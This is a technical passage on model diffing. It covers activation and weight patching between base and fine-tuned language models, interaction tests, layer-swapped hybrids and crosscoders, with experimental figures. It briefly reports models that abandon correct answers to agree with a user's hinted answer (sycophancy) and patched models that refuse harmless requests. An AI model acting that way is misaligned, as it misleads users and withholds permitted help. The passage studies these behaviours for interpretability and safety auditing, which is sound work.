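Asiaee then applied the method to Pythia-410M, an open language model with 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Each fine-tuning run updated all the weights, using 1,024 examples from one of three question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts). The score was the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. The results below are averages over three seeds, and gains in the score are in nats (natural-log units). A gain of 3.82 nats makes the reference answer's tokens about 46 times as likely on average (geometric mean).

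| | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from fine-tuning | 1.21 | 3.82 | 8.38 |
| Recovery with 3 components | 22% | 74% | 92% |
| Recovery with 5 components | 34% | 93% | 103% |
| Recovery with 16 components | 69% | 98% | 102% |
| Recovery with all 408 | 100% | 100% | 101% |
| Share of the gain from the end-of-sequence token | 6% | 89% | 62% |
| Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | 2.0%, 3.5% | 22.7%, 23.9% | 40.4%, 54.1% |

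On MMLU and PubMedQA, copying the activations of about one per cent of the components recovered nearly all of the gain. Similarly, in a single run with the larger Pythia-1.4B on PubMedQA, copying five components recovered 94 per cent of the gain. In that run, copying five random components recovered 4 per cent, and copying the five whose activations had changed most made the model perform much worse than the base model.

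The last two rows of the table make these results less impressive. An MMLU answer is one option letter followed by the end-of-sequence token, and the model mostly learned to stop after the letter. Its accuracy stayed below the 25 per cent it would get by guessing.

In the PubMedQA training set, 93 per cent of examples had the answer "yes". The tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of the test questions, and its accuracy matched that of always choosing the most common answer. The five components therefore carry a format, a stopping rule and a tendency to answer "yes", but little or no biomedical knowledge.

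A developer who scores a safety run by the log-probability of a standard refusal could make the same mistake. If the tuned model has learned to give short answers and stop, the score will rise partly for that reason, and patching will identify the components that handle stopping. Scoring the refusal and the end-of-sequence token separately would reveal the problem.

Stopping explains only 6 per cent of the gain on GSM8K, which was also the domain where the gain was most spread out across components. Perhaps simple habits are concentrated in a few components and richer changes are more spread out, but three domains are too few to tell, and the model also hardly improved at mathematics.

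The rankings also depend on choices that a developer might think unimportant. On MMLU, ranking components by their effect on accuracy gave an order unrelated to the one based on log-probability. Rankings from repeated fine-tuning runs with new seeds and calibration samples had an average correlation of 0.96 on GSM8K but only 0.44 on MMLU. To save time, Asiaee had scored components in groups, which leaves out some effects that pass through other members of the group. With exact scores, the average number of MLP blocks among the top five for GSM8K rose from 1.3 to 4.7, but recovery rose only from 34 to 42 per cent, so quite different lists of components can recover similar amounts.

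On PubMedQA, patching all the attention heads recovered 103 per cent of the gain and patching all the MLP blocks recovered 104 per cent, although the two sets have no component in common. On GSM8K, the heads alone recovered 74 per cent and the MLP blocks alone −161 per cent, but patching both recovered 100 per cent. The tuned MLP outputs apparently help there only when combined with the tuned head outputs.

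### Does patching show where to train?

If a few components carry a behaviour, training only those might be efficient. Asiaee tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small added update called an adapter. One set of adapters updated the layers containing the heads that ranked highest in the patching experiment. Others updated random layers, the layers whose weights had moved most in full fine-tuning, the layers whose activations best separated the domain from others, or all 24 layers at a lower rank. Every comparison used the same number of trainable parameters.

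On GSM8K, the layers chosen by patching gave the worst average result of the five, with a loss (negative log-probability per token) of 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for adapting all layers. On MMLU and PubMedQA they gave the best average, but by less than the variation between seeds. Asiaee again found no clear advantage over random layers when training only one to three layers, where a good choice should matter most.

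This wasn't the strongest possible test. Asiaee chose layers by their attention heads alone, although MLP blocks were often at the top of the full ranking. There is also a theoretical reason why good recovery need not make for good training. Asiaee proves that there is an adapter whose expected loss satisfies

loss of adapter ≤ loss of tuned model + L × (patching gap + fitting gap)

Here L limits how fast the loss can change with the model's outputs. The patching gap is the average distance between the outputs of the patched and tuned models, and the fitting gap is the distance between the patched model and that adapter. Patching can make the patching gap small, but it inserts activations that the tuned model has already computed, and a small adapter may be unable to compute them itself.

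Researchers who edit facts in language models had found a similar result. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which copies activations from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, and found that it does not indicate which layer to edit. One explanation it offers is that an edit in one layer can override information stored in another.

### Carrying a change without having changed

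Asiaee calls the components that carry the gain "specialist mediators" and defines them by the effect of patching them, so more than one set may qualify. An experiment with a known intervention target shows that the mediators can be far from that target.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" They trained only an adapter on the MLP block of layer 3, which raised accuracy from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. The most visible internal change was at layer 18, where the model represents numbers as positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These circles were noticeably cleaner after training.

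Todd and colleagues patched the tuned model's positions on a set of these circles into the base model, but accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent. Patching random directions had equally little effect. Patching the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. The residual stream at layer 18 therefore carried the new ability, even though the only trained block was 15 layers earlier. The change in positions on the circles was the easiest to interpret, but it accounted for almost none of the improvement.

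The improved answers would not have shown which layer was trained, either. Todd and colleagues repeated the training at each layer in turn, and an adapter on almost any MLP block up to about layer 14 could fix nearly all the errors on sums slightly beyond the training range. Comparing activations layer by layer from the input would have identified the trained layer here, but only because training did not change the earliest layers.

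Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the tuned model needs the activations that carry the behaviour. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped key and value vectors between the base and tuned models. A model stores these vectors for earlier tokens and uses them to generate later ones. They trained three models on 12 behaviours each. Given the tuned model's vectors, the base model would answer in German or refuse harmless requests, even though its own weights were generating the answer. Giving the tuned model the base model's vectors mostly removed these behaviours. Skills such as extracting structured records generally did not transfer, so they seem to depend on the tuned weights while the model generates its answer.

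In one case, patching the stored vectors into the base Llama-3.1-8B was enough to make it reason step by step even when told not to, but the tuned model kept doing this without them. A developer who patched only into the base model would have overestimated how much the tuned model relies on these vectors. Loos and Eberle used adapters with a low learning rate for their main experiments, and found that models trained with higher rates or full fine-tuning seemed to rely less on the stored vectors.

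Even a component that training did change may have little effect on its own. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) split the base and tuned models at a fixed layer and ran each model's late layers on the intermediate state from each model. The four combinations show how the changed late layers affect the output on both base and tuned intermediate states, much like the two versions of own change. The score was how strongly each combination favored the tuned model's next token over the base model's at the first point where the two models disagreed.

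For OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned late layers worked about equally well on either model's state, adding 3.43 logits on the base model's and 3.28 on the tuned model's. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added only 0.76 logits on the base model's state but 2.44 on the tuned model's, so most of their effect depended on changes in earlier layers.

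Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses. One model in each pair learned to give them after plain instructions, and the other after meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the tuned early layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two training runs with the same target answers can therefore differ in how much the late layers depend on changes to the early ones.

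*Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect, such as a point where several signals combine. To find where training made the change, a developer can instead copy a component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, leaving the base model's inputs unchanged.

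## Copying weights, and copying two parts at once

In the chain from X to Y to Z, training reversed only Y's rule, but patching Z's activation still reproduces the tuned model's output. Copying Z's weights has no effect on the output, because both models compute Z by the same rule. Copying Y's weights reproduces the new output in full. In a chain this simple, copying weights distinguishes the component that changed from the one that only relays the change.

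An activation patch inserts f′(p′), but after a weight patch the component returns f′(p), so only its own change at p enters the network. If training did not change a component's function, copying all its weights has no effect on any prompt. But copying a changed component's weights may also have no effect if its new behaviour needs an input that only the tuned model supplies.

### Grafting single weights

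Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copied individual weights instead of whole components, which they called grafting. A mask γ has a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and the grafted model has the weights

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They started from the weights that had moved most in training and adjusted the mask by gradient descent until the grafted model did well on the task.

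RoBERTa-base is a small language model, fine-tuned here on tasks such as classifying sentiment. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 per cent of the model, recovered at least 95 per cent of the tuned model's performance. Average accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 per cent on two-sentence tasks. Copying the same number of weights, but choosing those that had changed most, did much worse, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance.

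The search for a mask is a kind of training, because it minimises the loss on the task, so it may find a few weights that are enough to do the task but are not the ones the tuned model relies on. Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts after training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with AdamW, a common choice for language models, unless they also penalised the total movement of the weights. An ordinary safety run may therefore have no graft this small.

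### Swapping a head or a neuron

*Weight Patching* copies the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron at a time. In the models it studies, a neuron has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and up weights. The neuron applies a nonlinear function to the gate result and multiplies it by the up result. Its down weights then write the product into the residual stream. For each neuron, the method copies all three sets of weights.

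For an attention head, the method copies only the query and output weights. Many current models share one set of keys and values among several heads, so copying those would alter the other heads too. Because the copy is partial, a head that behaves as it did before training can get a nonzero score, while an unchanged neuron always scores zero. For example, if training doubled a head's query weights and halved its key weights, the head would attend exactly as before, but copying only the query weights into the base model would double its attention scores. The test would also miss a change confined to the keys or values.

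The method also needs a yardstick for open-ended answers, where an instruction such as "write in capital letters" affects every token. *Weight Patching* runs the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on matched prompts without it, and averages the difference between the residual streams at a fixed position:

v = average of [z(with instruction) − z(without instruction)]

It computes such a direction at each candidate layer, adds it to the base model's stream, and keeps the layer where this best restores the behaviour. The chosen v is the anchor direction. F(M, x) is then the similarity between v and model M's stream at that place on prompt x, and the score of component c is the average over prompts of

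[F(base with c's tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

This recovers an internal direction instead of a behaviour, so it misses any part of the ability that the direction does not capture. Only six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, gave directions reliable enough to use. They included avoiding commas, adding a title and writing entirely in capitals.

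Testing every neuron this way requires a separate intervention for each. *Weight Patching* therefore approximates the numerator of the score by

Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ, summing over the weights p in the component

where Δθₚ is how far training moved weight p and the gradient comes from the base model. One gradient computation covers all components at once. The table compares the exact and approximate scores, averaged over the six tasks, with times on three consumer graphics cards.

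| Model | Overlap of top 20 heads | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact neuron scores | Time for approximate neuron scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

One would use the fast score to make a shortlist and the exact score to check it. In the largest model, though, a shortlist of 1,000 would miss about half of the most important neurons, so they would never get an exact score. The fast score can also miss a component that matters only after another one has changed, because it uses gradients from the unmodified base model.

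### From early neurons to late ones

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked neurons in the early layers highest. Knocking out a few of the top-ranked heads sharply worsened the tuned model's performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of that performance. Knocking out the early neurons from the weight ranking worsened performance more, and restoring them recovered more.

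*Weight Patching* interprets this as a hierarchy in which early neurons create a signal representing the instruction, middle-layer heads gather it and steer it into the anchor direction, and later neurons turn it into text. Components after the anchor layer cannot affect the anchor score, so for these the paper measured how close an intervention brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. The critical heads also attended to the instruction much more in the tuned model than in the base model, which fits a routing role.

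To link the stages, *Weight Patching* took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and looked for neurons whose weight changes would supply what each head needed. These neurons overlapped with those from the weight ranking by about 0.35 on average, and by 0.54 to 0.57 for the best-matching head. I would expect some overlap anyway, since both procedures multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same anchor score.

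The method may also explain part of the contrast between heads and neurons, because it copies all of a neuron's weights but only half of the kinds of weight a head has. However, MLP weights moved more than attention weights on average, which separately points towards the neurons. Copying the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons into the base model restored a substantial part of its instruction following, and components chosen by the weight ranking consistently did better than those chosen by the activation ranking.

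The tasks seem to share a layout but use different neurons, since restoring 2,000 early neurons chosen for one task usually helped most on that task. The early neurons also acted as a group. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of them could make performance collapse.

### Heads that carry sycophancy

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), a study of sycophancy, shows that the parts of a model that carry a behaviour need not be the parts where it was learned. The study examined models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they produce without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

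When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the tuned model, it gave in to hints about as often as before. This suggests that training had not put the sycophancy into those heads. Copying the early layers of a fine-tuned model into its base model did make the base model give in more, so copying weights could change the behaviour in this set-up.

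Copying a base head into the tuned model removes the head's own change at p′, because the head still receives the tuned model's inputs. This test would detect a head whose new rule matters only on new inputs, which copying a tuned head into the base model could miss. The result still covers only query and output weights, except in the Tulu models, where swapping keys and values also made little difference.

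Gupta and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained checkpoint to the next checkpoint, which had gone through reinforcement learning. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Attention patterns are activations, so they may differ because the weights in those layers changed or because the inputs to those layers did.

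### When two changes need each other

In the earlier example, the safety run taught an early component to write a "dangerous request" marker and a later head to refuse when it reads one. Copying only the early component's weights into the base model has no effect because no later head responds to the marker, and copying only the head's weights has no effect because the marker is never written. Each copy therefore scores zero, although the two together produce the whole behaviour. If training instead created two components that can each trigger a refusal alone, copying either one is enough to produce the behaviour. The table gives the refusal score in both cases.

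| Components with tuned weights | Both changes needed | Either change enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The interaction in the last row is

score(both) − score(first only) − score(second only) + score(neither)

and is zero when the two effects simply add up. Copying into the base model finds neither component in the first case. Copying base weights into the tuned model finds both there, because removing either one stops the refusals, but finds neither in the second case. A developer who copies in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

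When more than two components have changed, copying single components in both directions is not enough, because each copy tests one component against all the others together. Testing every pair is possible only for short lists. Asiaee's 408 components in Pythia-410M would form 83,028 pairs, and the individual neurons would form far more.

### The four-cell test

Zhou's way of crossing early and late layers avoids the problem of pairs, because it treats each part of the network as one component. Let Y be the score, the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus that of the base model's. Write T for layers from the tuned model and B for layers from the base model, with the early layers first. The interaction is

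C = [Y(T, T) − Y(T, B)] − [Y(B, T) − Y(B, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of installing the tuned late layers after tuned early layers, and the second is the effect of installing them after base early layers. Swapping the two middle terms leaves C unchanged, but expresses it as the extra effect of installing the tuned early layers when tuned rather than base late layers follow them. C is therefore a property of the pair, and a positive value does not show which half training changed more.

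In the earlier example, a component went from 2p to 3p. Its own change was 1 on the old input and 4 on the new one, and the difference of 3 is the interaction.

For OpenMath2 on mathematics prompts, the two brackets were almost equal, at 3.28 and 3.43 logits, so C is −0.15, and its confidence interval includes zero. Zhou then measured C for seven models descended from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, with the late layers starting at layer 19 of 32.

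| Tuned model | Interaction C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tulu after its final stage | +2.20 |

More training does not always produce a large interaction. Zhou continued the base model's training on code and on biomedical text, which improved its predictions in both fields by nearly 5 per cent, but C stayed within 0.02 of zero on the common prompts. C does rise across the Tulu models, which come from successive stages of one training sequence. The stages also differ in their data, so this rise doesn't show what DPO or reinforcement learning contributes in general.

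The experiment with meaningless codes is better controlled because both versions of each model learned identical responses. The codes raised C in all six comparisons, by 2.09 to 9.50 logits, but C stayed negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the direction of the shift, but not about the size or sign of the interaction.

These differences also affect which token a model chooses. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, installing the tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22 per cent of cases when they ran on the base model's state, and in 51 per cent when they ran on the tuned model's state.

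### What single patches cannot distinguish

Kadu and colleagues study the same difficulty within one model, where the replacement activations come from other prompts. Suppose component A feeds component B, and one number summarises each output, a and b. Normally a is a₀. If the researcher patches A and lets B recompute, and B responds linearly, every resulting state lies on the line b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B and leaves A alone, every state lies on the line a = a₀. Now consider the term

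(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

It is zero on both lines, so adding any multiple of it to a hypothesis does not change the hypothesis's predictions for single patches. Kadu and colleagues call the set of such undetectable terms the blind space.

Suppose both outputs are normally 0 and B copies A. One hypothesis predicts a score of a + b, and the other predicts a + b + a(b − a).

| Patch | a | b | First hypothesis | Rival |
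|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 2, leave A alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the joint patch distinguishes them. Kadu and colleagues measure how common such ambiguities are by counting coefficients. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches along the two lines fix 7 combinations of them, leaving 30 per cent undetermined. With five components there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix only 16 combinations, leaving 71.4 per cent undetermined.

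These figures assume linear connections between the components. If the connection is instead a normalisation step of the kind transformers use, the simplest undetectable polynomial has degree 5. If it is a softmax, no polynomial is undetectable.

Kadu and colleagues then measured an interaction directly in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Chhabra and colleagues also used. They paired a Name Mover, one of the heads that copy the right name, with an S-Inhibition head, which steers it away from the repeated one. With u and v as replacement outputs for the S-Inhibition head and the Name Mover, and 0 for a head's normal output, they computed

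Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If this deviation is zero, the Name Mover's measured effect stays the same after the other head changes. In the median run, the typical deviation was 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's usual effect, though the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small deviation in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the control values were not clearly above numerical noise.

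The interaction was small, but a cubic model fitted to the single patches mispredicted the contrast by 7.45 logits, while guessing zero was off by 0.010. Running the missing combinations was easier and far more accurate than fitting the model.

The test also fixes the Name Mover's output, which leaves out the S-Inhibition head's main effect, changing what the Name Mover writes. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found much larger interactions on the same task between one head and the rest of the model. Inserting one Name Mover's normal output into a run on an altered prompt raised the right name's margin by 2.58 logits. Inserting its altered output into a normal run lowered it by only 0.29. The difference between these two numbers is exactly the interaction, and it arises here because other heads already produce much of the same effect.

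Scores for single heads can also be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a group of heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the margin fell by about 4.8 logits, but when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

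### From two prompts to two models

The arithmetic of the four runs is the same whether we compare two models or two prompts. The effect of patching tuned activations into the base model still differs by the interaction from the effect of patching base activations into the tuned model. This allows for results like that of Loos and Eberle, who could switch on step-by-step reasoning in a base Llama model but could not switch it off in the tuned one.

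The blind term takes on a more specific meaning. Let a′ and b′ be the tuned model's values on a prompt, and suppose A is B's only input. At the point where the developer patches both components, the term becomes

(a′ − a₀)(b′ − what the base version of B computes from a′)

The second factor is B's own change on its tuned input. If training changed only A, this factor is zero, and patching A alone gives both components their tuned values. If training changed both A's output and B's function, the joint patch produces a state that neither single patch produces. Single patches are therefore poor at detecting changes when training changed two connected components to work together, which is the case a developer most needs to understand.

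The percentages do not apply to a pair of models, because they describe sweeps over many replacement values and a pair supplies only one replacement per component on a given prompt. With five components, there are 32 ways to choose which to patch, and single patches plus the unpatched run cover six of them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's output moves, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. Small differences between prompts should therefore produce very small interactions, and a linear later computation produces none. But the result assumes that the later layers are the same in all four runs. In the example with 2p and 3p, both versions of the component are linear and the interaction is still 3, because training changed the function itself.

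For the same reason, the small deviation in GPT-2 small is little evidence that changes from training are additive. Zhou's measurements are more relevant. Across the five instruction-tuned pairs, the interaction was 1.68 logits, more than twice the 0.76 logits that the tuned late layers added when given the base model's state.

### Hybrids that behave like neither model

Each of these tests runs a network that nobody trained. Its later layers may receive activations that neither model would normally produce, so the result may reflect a mismatch rather than a learned mechanism. This may explain why Asiaee got −161 per cent recovery on GSM8K from patching only the MLP blocks.

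Some hybrids work well. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) swaps layers between two 64-layer checkpoints from reinforcement learning on code, which differ in how often their programs run out of time. Swapping layers 24 to 31 produced roughly half of the difference in timeouts, and swapping layers 16 to 47 produced all of it or slightly more. Hybrids that joined the checkpoints at a single cut still solved 32.8 to 37.4 per cent of the problems, wherever the cut was.

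Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found less orderly results when Apertus, a 32-layer model, judged whether German textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. On a scale where 0 is guessing and negative values mean ranking the texts the wrong way round, the base model scored 0.43 and the version after supervised fine-tuning scored −0.04. Replacing the base model's first eight layers with the tuned model's gave −0.50, worse than either model. Replacing only the first layer gave 0.73, better than either.

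As a control, Laubrock built the same kind of hybrids and tested them on judging whether factual statements were true, an ability that fine-tuning had changed little. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two original models, compared with 6 of 18 on the textbook summaries, so joining the layers does not seem to disrupt the model in general. But the models were good at judging facts and close to guessing on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock points out that a fairer control would be a judgement on which the models are also near chance and which fine-tuning did not change.

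Even a hybrid that works properly supports only a limited conclusion. Laubrock's swaps show that the early layers' weights are enough to transfer the difference to the other model, but not that those layers compute all of it, since the later layers still turn their output into an answer.

Zhou checked for several kinds of mismatch. Putting a model's own intermediate state back into it reproduced its output exactly, so the patching code itself added no error. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's changed the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. The interaction also stayed positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou set the start of the late layers, from 40 per cent of the way through the network to the final block. These checks make it unlikely that a simple misalignment or a lucky choice of boundary explains the interaction. However, the hybrids are still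 artificial, and Zhou measured their effect on the next token, not on full generated answers.

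## How crosscoders compare two models

Copying activations or weights between models can show which components carry a change, but not what the change is about. To describe it as, say, a new response to requests for weapons, the developer needs features. Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model produces two dictionaries that differ partly by chance and then have to be matched. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024. Later versions keep the basic design but often replace the original training objective, which produced many false differences.

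### One code, two decoders

The developer runs both models on the same text and records the residual stream at the same layer of each. For every token this gives a pair of vectors, h_base and h_tuned. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single sparse code

z = ReLU(E_base·h_base + E_tuned·h_tuned + c)

and then reconstructs each model's activation from that code with a separate decoder:

ĥ_base = D_base·z + b_base

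ĥ_tuned = D_tuned·z + b_tuned

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. Column j of each decoder, written d_base,ⱼ or d_tuned,ⱼ, is the direction of latent j in that model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes the crosscoder as essentially an SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end.

A latent therefore has two directions, one for each model, but only one strength, zⱼ, on each token. The two directions are useful because training may rotate a feature, which the theorems on learned variables assume doesn't happen. The single strength suits only features that are active on the same tokens in both models, and several of the problems below arise when a feature isn't.

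The original loss is

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + μ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_tuned,ⱼ‖)

averaged over tokens. The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The last is an L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of the active latents and so keeps the code sparse, and μ sets its weight.

Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths of a latent's two directions, although the more obvious choice would have been to join the directions into one long vector and use its length. Adding the lengths favours latents that belong to only one model. If a latent has length 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, removing the base part lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. The length of the joined vector would fall only from 1.005 to 1, so there would be much less pressure to remove the base part.

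After training, the developer sorts the latents by relative decoder norm:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when a latent's directions in the base and tuned models have equal length, and 1 when the latent has no base direction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is at least 0.9.

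Lindsey and colleagues found that a million latents in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet fell into three obvious groups: base-only, tuned-only and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions, perhaps because the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The open replication found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with about 225 tuned-only and 60 base-only latents out of 16,384.

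The exclusive latents were less useful as a short list of differences between the models than they first appeared. Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of them, and Minder and colleagues later showed that many such latents are not actually exclusive to one model.

### Two ways to get a false difference

Complete shrinkage can happen when a feature is weaker in the base model than in the tuned one. Suppose it contributes a vector of length 1 to the tuned model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and take zⱼ = 1 and μ = 1. Representing the base part exactly adds 0.4 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error. Any length in between also adds more than 0.16 to the total loss, so training shrinks the base direction to zero. The tuned direction shrinks only to 0.5. The true relative norm is 0.8, but the crosscoder's directions give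 1, so the latent wrongly looks specific to the tuned model.

Latent decoupling happens when a concept is active on somewhat different inputs in the two models. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both, with length 1. It is active in both models on 80 prompts, in the tuned model alone on 10 and in the base model alone on another 10. The best description has three latents, a shared one for the 80 prompts and an exclusive one for each set of 10. But two exclusive latents, each active on 90 prompts, reconstruct the activations just as well.

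| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries used | 3 | 2 |
| L1 penalty, in units of μ | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Total count of active latents | 80 + 10 + 10 = 100 | 90 + 90 = 180 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both descriptions, and the second uses one fewer dictionary entry. The second description's "tuned-only" latent is wrong on 80 of the 90 prompts where it is active.

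In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one tuned-only and one base-only, that had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. In some pairs they were almost never active together, which suggests that both models encode certain concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions. A tuned-only latent may therefore reflect a change in when the model uses a concept rather than a new concept.

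### Checking a latent against the base model

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues check how much of the base model's activation a supposedly tuned-only latent can explain. Their method, latent scaling, takes the latent's tuned direction and finds the multiplier β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β·zⱼ·d_tuned,ⱼ − h_base‖²

over many tokens. They compute β_tuned in the same way and take the ratio β_base / β_tuned. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

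In the first example above, the ratio is 0.4, the feature's relative strength in the base model. In the second, the base model has the concept on 80 of the 90 prompts where the latent is active, so the ratio is about 0.89. Real ratios are less clean because features overlap in activation space and a latent can partly explain activations that come from something else.

Two more ratios distinguish the causes. A shrunken feature is missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and so shows up in the reconstruction error, while a decoupled feature is in the reconstruction because other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, replacing h_base and h_tuned first with the reconstruction errors and then with the reconstructions. They accept a latent as specific to the tuned model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below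 0.5. The shrunken latent fails the first test with a ratio of 0.4, and the decoupled latent fails the second with 0.89.

They also tried to prevent the errors by changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. BatchTopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, so that an average of k are active per token. The loss no longer penalises long decoder directions, so there is no pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active latents and decoupling uses more of them. In the table, the two-latent description uses 180 activations and the three-latent one uses 100. The three-latent description still needs an extra dictionary entry, so a very small dictionary might favour the wrong description even with BatchTopK.

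BatchTopK produces less stable latents than an L1 penalty. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two in eight models and found that the 50 most important latents of ordinary SAEs recurred across random seeds less often with BatchTopK in all eight, although Gemma 2 2B was one of the less affected models.

### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base model with its chat version. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time, and was trained on a mixture of web pages and chats. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 tuned-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. The table gives these results and those for four other pairs. A latent counts as false if latent scaling gives a ratio above 0.6.

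| Tuned model | Tuned-only latents with L1 | Of these, false | Tuned-only latents with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, trained further on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

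Of the 3,176 latents, 982 have both ratios below 0.6, 201 have both below 0.4, and only 13 have both below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 979 latents below 0.4 and 301 below 0.2, so it finds more tuned-specific latents even though its official list is far shorter. A cut-off of 0.9 on the relative norm excludes most of these latents.

The last two rows matter most for a safety run, which may resemble narrow further training more than the conversion of a base model into a chatbot. The BatchTopK list is empty in both rows, even though the runs did change the models. Either the changes were too small for this dictionary to capture, or training altered how the model uses features it already had. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) modifies the method for narrow training.

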